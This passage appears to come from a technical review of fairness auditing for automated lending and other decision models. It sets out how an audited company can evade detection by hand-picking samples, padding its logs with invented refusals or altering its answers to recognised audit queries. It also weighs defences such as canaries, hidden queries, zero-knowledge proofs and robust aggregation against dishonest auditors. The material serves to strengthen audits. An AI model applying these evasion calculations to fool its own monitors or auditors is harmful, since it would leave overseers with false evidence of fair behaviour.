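Each sample underwent seven tests. Six were the Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler and maximum mean discrepancy tests, each run once on group and decision alone and once with people's other traits included. The seventh was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the decisions. The table shows the highest disparate impact ratio of any sample that passed all seven.

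| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the first four datasets, no undetected sample had a ratio close to 0.8. On the income data, samples with ratios above 0.8 went undetected at both sample sizes, so an auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would have passed a model that fails it. On the travel and fraud data, undetected samples also had ratios of about 0.8 or higher at both sizes.

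These figures describe a bad case for the auditor, because each is the best result from many attempts by an auditee assumed to know which tests it faces. An authority can make such results harder to achieve by accepting only one submission and keeping some details of its tests secret.

### Small violations and rare decisions

A small violation is harder to catch because a sample can hide it while differing less from the full data. Suppose a large lender approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. A sample with the same rate for group A reaches 0.8 if its rate for group B is 40%, two points too high. In a random sample of 100 people from group B, chance alone typically moves the rate by about five points, so the authority could not tell a selected sample from a random one. It would need about 2,400 people from group B before a two-point gap was twice the typical chance error.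 If the true rate for group B were 25%, the sample's rate would have to be 15 points too high to reach 0.8, and about 33 people would be enough by the same standard.

Larger samples vary less by chance, so distorted samples are easier to detect. In the experiment, doubling the sample size lowered the best undetected ratio on every dataset, though by only 0.01 for employment. The study concludes that increasing the sample size is the most effective way to limit manipulation.

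The fraud data are an exception to the rule that large violations are easy to catch. Their true ratio was 0.35, but only about 1% of cases had the outcome the model was predicting, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 positive decisions. With 1,000 people in each group, a sample with 15 positives in one group and five in the other has a ratio of 0.33, while a sample with ten in each has a ratio of 1, even though the two samples may differ in only ten rows.

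An auditor should plan for both the number of positive decisions in the sample and its total size. *AS 2315* lets auditors examine some items in full and sample the rest. An auditor could similarly check every positive decision, take a random sample of the negative ones, and scale up the sampled negatives to their full number before calculating the rates.

### Combining tests

Combining tests helps because each is sensitive to different distortions. In the experiment, samples with a small Wasserstein distance from the full data often failed the tests based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Including income in a test might also catch a sample whose refused applicants were unusually poor, which a test of group and decision alone would miss.

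However, running more tests produces more false alarms. If the seven tests were independent and each used 95% confidence, about 30% of honestly drawn samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a single failure is a better reason to request more data than to accuse the auditee of cheating.

An authority with the full data can also calculate the disparate impact ratio without using the sample. The test then mainly helps establish whether the auditee submitted misleading evidence. Testing a submitted sample requires at least as much access as drawing a new one, but gives weaker protection.

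### When the full data are padded

Comparing a sample with the full data won't reveal padding if the full data are padded too. Suppose the lender has added to its log the 400 invented refusals that bring both groups' approval rates to 25%. A random sample from the log will normally pass every representativeness test because it represents the padded log. The 800 genuine records could even fail those tests because they differ from the padded log.

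The safeguards therefore protect against different kinds of manipulation.

| | Hand-picked sample from an honest log | Refusals deleted from the log | Invented people in the log | Duplicates in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor draws the sample from the log | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Lender commits to its records | Misses | Detects later deletions | Detects later additions | Detects later additions |
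| Auditor matches rows to an outside source | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects if the source lists each application once |
| Auditor removes duplicates | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Authority tests the sample against the log | Often detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The strongest safeguard against selection is for the auditor to draw the sample, while the most important safeguard against padding is matching rows to an outside source. An auditor who can do both should trace a random sample from the log to the outside source, and a second random sample from the source back to the log. Commitments make padding harder because the lender must invent applicants before it knows the final gap. None of these checks would flag real people whom the lender had encouraged to apply only so that it could refuse them.

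### Privacy and confidentiality

Companies may object that wider access would expose trade secrets. Franzese and colleagues argue that companies have strong reasons to resist any audit that reveals their models, and that disclosing training data can be illegal in fields such as medicine.

EU law already combines auditor access with secrecy. Under the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, auditors of very large platforms can see all the data they need, including personal data, and can visit the company's premises. The Act also requires these audits to ensure confidentiality and professional secrecy.

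The AI Act also makes code harder for authorities to obtain than data. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authorities that can demand a high-risk system's development data can get its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if checks based on the company's data and documents have proved insufficient. Putting data before code suits an audit of demographic parity, which requires no code.

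An auditor cannot compare racial groups without data on race, but applicants may not want a lender or an auditor to hold that information. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that companies use such data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*. The EU amended the AI Act that July, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This gives providers a legal basis for checking their own systems, but does not by itself give outside auditors access to the data.

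Auditors can also limit the data they see, because calculating demographic parity requires only a code number, a group and a decision for each applicant. OATH limits it further with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the lender prove that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. The auditor learns whether the gap is below the limit and how many applications came from each group, but not what any applicant submitted.

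Withholding names protects applicants' privacy but makes padding harder to detect. An auditor who never sees a name cannot phone the applicant or look for them in another organisation's records. A trusted third party, such as a credit bureau, could do the matching and report only how many rows had no match. Otherwise, the auditor could request names only for the rows selected for tracing. In the lender's padded log, this would reveal about 20 names out of 1,200.

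## Checking that audit answers match real decisions

An auditor can choose a representative set of people and still get a false result if the lender gives the auditor different answers from those it gives real applicants. This can happen when the auditor sends test applications to the lender's model and records the answers, instead of inspecting past decisions. A lender that recognises the test applications can run them through a fairer model, or override a few answers, and leave its real decisions unchanged.

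Companies can often easily recognise an audit because regulators currently have to notify them in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report of a company reacting to regulators' queries, though the case concerns scam adverts in Meta's public advert library rather than fairness. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators' search results were accurate but a poor guide to the adverts that nobody had searched for.

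### How few altered answers matter

Changing one answer moves a group's selection rate by one divided by the number of people in that group. If the auditor accepts any gap up to a set tolerance, the number of answers the lender has to change is:

m = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group, rounded up

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, half from each group, and the lender's gap is 0.01 (one percentage point) above the tolerance. Each changed answer moves its group's rate by half a point, so the lender has to change only two. If one group had 40 applications instead of 200, changing one of its answers would move its rate by 2.5 points, which is more than enough.

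### Canaries

A canary is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows. For example, the auditor could ask some real applicants for their decision letters and include their applications among the 400. If the lender tells the auditor it approved an applicant whose letter was a refusal, either the lender altered the answer or its model has changed since it sent the letter.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from the provider's public service or from people hired to label the cases. Hired labellers are a weaker source because they supply the correct answer, which may differ from the one the model gave. In the tests on COMPAS data described below, the models were right about two-thirds of the time, so checking against correct answers would make about a third of their unaltered answers look altered.

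With k canaries among n queries, of which the provider alters m, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary and so cannot avoid altering it. Each canary exposes the provider with probability q·m/n, and the provider avoids detection only if all k canaries come back unaltered.

If q is 0.8 and the lender alters 20 of 400 answers, five canaries detect the alteration 18% of the time. If the lender alters only two, they detect it 2% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives 74 canaries in the first case and 748 in the second, which is more than the whole audit set.

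### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that makes the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will read:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of cases.
2. The provider answers every case and commits to the answers with a short digest, so it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random audit set from the candidates and reads only those answers, without revealing which ones.
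4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers it has read.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. In a simple version, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results without decrypting anything. Every unwanted answer has been multiplied by zero, so when the auditor decrypts the total, it gets the answer it wanted. The provider does the same calculation whichever answer the auditor wants.

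The lookups are fast. A lookup took about a millisecond with a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, and 3.6 seconds with eight gibibytes. These times exclude the preparation before the first query. Running the model itself on encrypted applications would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for most uses at present.

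The commitment does not prove that the answers match real decisions, because the lender can alter them before it commits. But it no longer knows which 400 matter, so it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. It also has to aim below the tolerance, since a random audit set may show a larger gap than the full candidate set does. Godinot and colleagues calculate the number of changes as:

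m = (true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group among the candidates

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the audit set)

Here δ is the chance of failing that the provider is willing to accept.

Suppose a lender has a true gap of 0.35 and the tolerance is 0.25. The audit set has 400 people, the candidate set has 2,000, and both are half group A and half group B. In an ordinary audit, the lender must change 0.10 × 200 = 20 answers, or 5% of the audit set. If the queries are hidden and the lender wants to pass 95% of the time, it needs a margin of √(2 ln 80 / 200) = 0.209. It must then change (0.10 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, which rounds up to 310, or 15.5% of the candidate set. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 18% in the ordinary audit to 48% with hidden queries.

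### How much the hidden queries add

Godinot and colleagues prove that 310 changes are enough for the lender to pass 95% of the time. They describe their theorem as showing that the protocol forces a provider to make many more changes, but the proof doesn't show that the lender needs 310. The margin comes from a general inequality that overstates how much random samples vary. An appendix accounts for the auditor reading a fifth of the candidates, which lowers the number to 288.

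A more direct estimate is even lower. The gap in a random audit set of this size typically differs from the gap among all candidates by at most 4.5 points. To pass 95% of the time, the lender needs a safety margin of about 1.645 times that, or 7.4 points, so about 174 changes would be enough.

| | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries, number from the theorem | Hidden queries, direct estimate | Hidden queries, no safety margin |
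|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 20 of 400 | 310 of 2,000 | 174 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Share changed | 5% | 15.5% | 8.7% | 5% |
| Chance that the reported gap passes | 100% | At least 95% | About 95% | About 50% |
| Chance that five canaries detect it | 18% | 48% | 30% | 18% |

In the last column, the lender changes just enough answers to bring the gap among the candidates down to the tolerance. It changes the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the canaries are no more likely to reveal the changes. When the groups have equal shares of both sets, as they do here, the whole gain in detection comes from the safety margin. Doubling the number of candidates would double the number of changes but barely affect the share of answers changed.

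The margin also shrinks as the audit set grows, because larger samples vary less. By the theorem's formula, it falls from 21 points for an audit set of 400 to 6.6 points for 4,000 and 2.1 points for 40,000. Over the same sizes, the chance of detection with five canaries falls from 48% to 29% and then to 22%, which is close to the 18% chance in an ordinary audit. An auditor who wants a more precise estimate of the gap therefore also needs more canaries.

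Hidden queries still make it harder for the provider to be sure of passing. In an ordinary audit, it can count how many answers it must change to make the gap between groups small enough to pass. With hidden queries, it must either change more answers or accept a real risk of failing.

### Results on credit, COMPAS and HateDay data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: data on credit card customers who might default, the COMPAS data on US defendants, and HateDay, a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. In each case, a provider wanted to hide half of its gap and pass the audit 80% of the time. The auditor read half of the candidates and had up to 50 canaries.

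| Data and protected attribute | True gap, points | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden queries | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Detection with 50 canaries, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
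| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues report that hiding the queries often roughly doubles the chance of detection. These figures come from putting each model's gap and group sizes into the formulas, not from testing detection on simulated providers, so they depend on the same theorem.

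The doubling also follows from the choice of tolerance. In all seven rows, the theorem's margin is larger than the tolerance, so the provider would have to bring its gap below zero, which is impossible. In that case, Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider removes the whole gap. In an ordinary audit the provider removes half, because they set the tolerance at half the true gap. Removing the whole gap takes twice the share of changes that removing half does, whatever the data.

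For race in the COMPAS data, the direct estimate gives about 94 changes instead of 156. The chance of detection with 50 canaries would then improve from 68% to about 75%, rather than to the reported 90%.

In the HateDay result, the smaller language group is 8% of the candidates, so the provider can remove the gap by changing 26 of 36,450 answers. The auditor could take all 50 canaries from that group, where each change has the most effect. By the same formula, this would raise the chance of detecting those 26 changes from 3% to 29%. The provider could avoid these canaries by changing answers in the larger group instead, but it would need about 11 times as many changes.

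### Comparing answers with what the auditor already knows

An auditor without canaries can still check whether the provider's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who has collected a private dataset with known outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. The auditor counts how often the provider's answers disagree with those outcomes and treats too many disagreements as a sign of manipulation.

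The data an auditor uses to check a provider's answers must stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a provider knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose a set of answers that is both plausible and fair, so a public benchmark gives no protection.

Even when the auditor uses private data, the provider can change some answers without failing the check, because the auditor has to allow for the real model's mistakes. Suppose the auditor sends a lender 400 applications, half from each group, and accepts up to 80 disagreements with the known outcomes. The lender's real model disagrees 60 times. The lender can then change 20 correct answers to wrong ones without exceeding the limit, which reduces the gap between the groups by ten percentage points. Changing answers that were already wrong lowers the number of disagreements.

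Assuming that every plausible model is equally likely, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also derive a detection rate, which depends on how unequal the known outcomes are. If the outcomes are so unequal that even the fair answers closest to them are at the limit of what the auditor accepts, detection is certain. If the outcomes are equal between the groups, the chance of detection is zero, because moving towards parity never makes the answers less plausible. In the original lender's case, half of each group is creditworthy, so this test could not expose the lender even if the lender hid its whole 25-point gap.

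The experiments used models that predict who has a job from US census data, and models that predict features such as whether a person is smiling from photographs of celebrities. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues manipulated the answers with four standard methods for making models fairer, which they applied only to the audit set. The providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points, which in most cases was nearly all of the original unfairness.

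They then set the limit on disagreements at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap a provider could hide fell to zero only for smiling, an easy task on which honest models rarely disagree with the labels. In the other three cases, a provider could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor sent. Lending is probably closer to these harder cases, since repayment is hard to predict accurately. Outcome data are also hard to collect for people lenders have refused.

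An earlier approach, described in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), relies on knowing what kind of model the company uses instead of knowing the outcomes. The auditor chooses queries whose answers narrow down which model of that kind it is. The audit is "manipulation-proof" if every model of that kind that gives the same answers has nearly the same gap. The company could then switch to another model of that kind after the audit without changing the gap much, as long as the new model gave the same answers. But this guarantee fails if the company can override individual answers, because the auditor then can't infer from the audit how the company treats anyone else.

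### Proving real decisions in zero knowledge

OATH checks real decisions instead of test queries, and the applicants' commitments stop the lender from altering those decisions before the audit. Franzese and colleagues also designed it to prevent model switching, in which a company gets one model certified and uses another on its customers. The lender commits to a model before it answers any applications. At the audit, it must prove that this model produced the decision in each randomly chosen record, without revealing the model or the application. The lender and the applicant sign their messages, so if a check fails, the auditor can tell which of them cheated.

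The guarantee holds only if the lender, the auditor and the applicants do not collude and the applicants give truthful information. It covers only decisions made by a model, because a lender cannot give this kind of proof for a loan officer's judgment.

With 3,800 checked records from each group, a lender that changed the reported gap by at least a quarter of a percentage point would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. Certifying the model took between 10 and 157 seconds in tests on five datasets. Larger models take longer. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate that the audit takes just under ten seconds per application on average, though the applicant does not have to wait for it.

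The published version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025), calls the result an "online fairness certificate" because it covers the data a company receives while the model is in use. A certificate based on a fixed dataset can become misleading if the applicants change.

*FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on a model's unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, without using individual records. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. It does not by itself show that customers' decisions come from that model, so an auditor would still need a check like OATH's.

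A proof of demographic parity can also be correct even when the lender has chosen carelessly within one group. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (2026), an MIT student project by Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, extends OATH with two tests that compare individuals. The first requires the same decision for any two applicants whose details, apart from group, are sufficiently similar. The second copies each applicant, changes only the group, and requires the same decision for both versions.

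The first test compares every pair of applicants, which means 319,600 comparisons for 800 applicants. A single violation fails the whole audit, so a lender with a strict cut-off could fail because of two people just on either side of it. The second test makes only one comparison per applicant, but the lender also has to commit to all the copies and their decisions, and the auditor has to check them. Any model that ignores the group field passes the second test, even if it uses postcodes or other details that reveal a person's group.

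### When one of the auditors is dishonest

All of these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit by many organisations, some of which may be working for the company. Hospitals or employers might each have a small set of sensitive records suitable for testing a language model. Each organisation queries the model with its own records and shares only four counts: the number of queries and the number of positive decisions for each of the two groups. Adding up the counts gives the same gap that a single auditor would find with all the records.

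Auditors, like auditees, can pad the data by sending invented counts. In one test, a language model flagged 21% of comments that mentioned Christians as toxic and 44% of those that mentioned Muslims. Twenty honest auditors measured this 23-point gap correctly. When two dishonest auditors joined them and sent false counts, the reported gap fell within the five-point tolerance.

AUDITOPUS, a system by Biswas and colleagues, spreads the audit over many rounds with a fixed number of queries per auditor. It compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones, so an honest auditor with unusual records does not look suspicious. If the largest deviation is S standard deviations, capped at eight, the system weights the new counts by 1/(1 + S)².

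Suppose an auditor has reported positive decisions for about half of its group A queries, then reports 150 out of 150. That is about 12 standard deviations from the number expected from its history, so the new counts get a weight of 1/81. If an honest auditor's counts are one standard deviation from the expected number, they get a weight of 1/4.

The main experiment used a language model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. It included 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The table shows how often the audit wrongly declared the model fair, alongside the rates with no defence and with two standard ways of limiting the effect of extreme reports.

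| | 27-point gap | 15-point gap | 6-point gap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Median of the auditors' rates | 5% | 46% | 20% | 24% |
| Average without the most extreme rates | 0% | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| AUDITOPUS | 0% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

With 19 dishonest auditors, 49% of the total, AUDITOPUS still never passed the models with the two larger gaps. It passed the model with the six-point gap in 20% of runs, because that gap is only about a point above the tolerance. The auditors exchange only small tables of counts, so the added overhead is negligible. However, someone has to approve each auditor to prevent one organisation from joining under many names.

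These attackers acted separately and adjusted their false counts every round, which is the behaviour the defence is meant to detect. An auditor that sent the same false counts every round would soon have a deviation close to zero and get almost full weight, more than most honest auditors. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade checks based on past behaviour, but argue that they could no longer respond to honest reports. Losing that ability may not matter much if the company already knows its own gap and can tell the dishonest auditor what to send.

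AUDITOPUS does not address altered answers either. Biswas and colleagues assume that the company cannot distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary use and so answers them honestly. They also assume that the honest auditors' records together represent everyone the model serves.

### Whether padded inputs would still pass

Verifying answers may not detect padding, because the answers for padded records can be true. If a candidate set contains the lender's 800 genuine applicants and 400 refusals it invented, the gap is zero even though no answer was altered, so canaries cannot detect the padding. The audit's result therefore depends on who supplies the candidate set.

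| Method | Source of the audited records | Would the lender's invented refusals pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden queries | A candidate set agreed by the lender and the auditor | Yes, if the auditor accepts them as candidates |
| Comparison with known outcomes | The auditor's private data | No, because the lender cannot add records |
| OATH | Applications received by the lender | Yes, if the lender can pose as applicants |
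| FairZK | Summary information about the model's inputs | Possibly, if the summary comes from padded data |
| AUDITOPUS | Each auditor's private data | Not through honest auditors, but a dishonest one can add invented counts |

Padding cannot help a lender pass the tests that compare pairs of applicants, because one pair of similar applicants with different decisions is enough to fail, and adding more people does not remove that pair. The lender would have to delete or alter one of the two records. However, these tests do not measure the gap between groups, so a lender could pass them honestly and still have a 25-point gap.

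For hidden queries, the auditor can exclude invented applicants by building the candidate set from people it has traced through an outside source. OATH needs a similar check when people apply, such as proof of identity from someone other than the lender.
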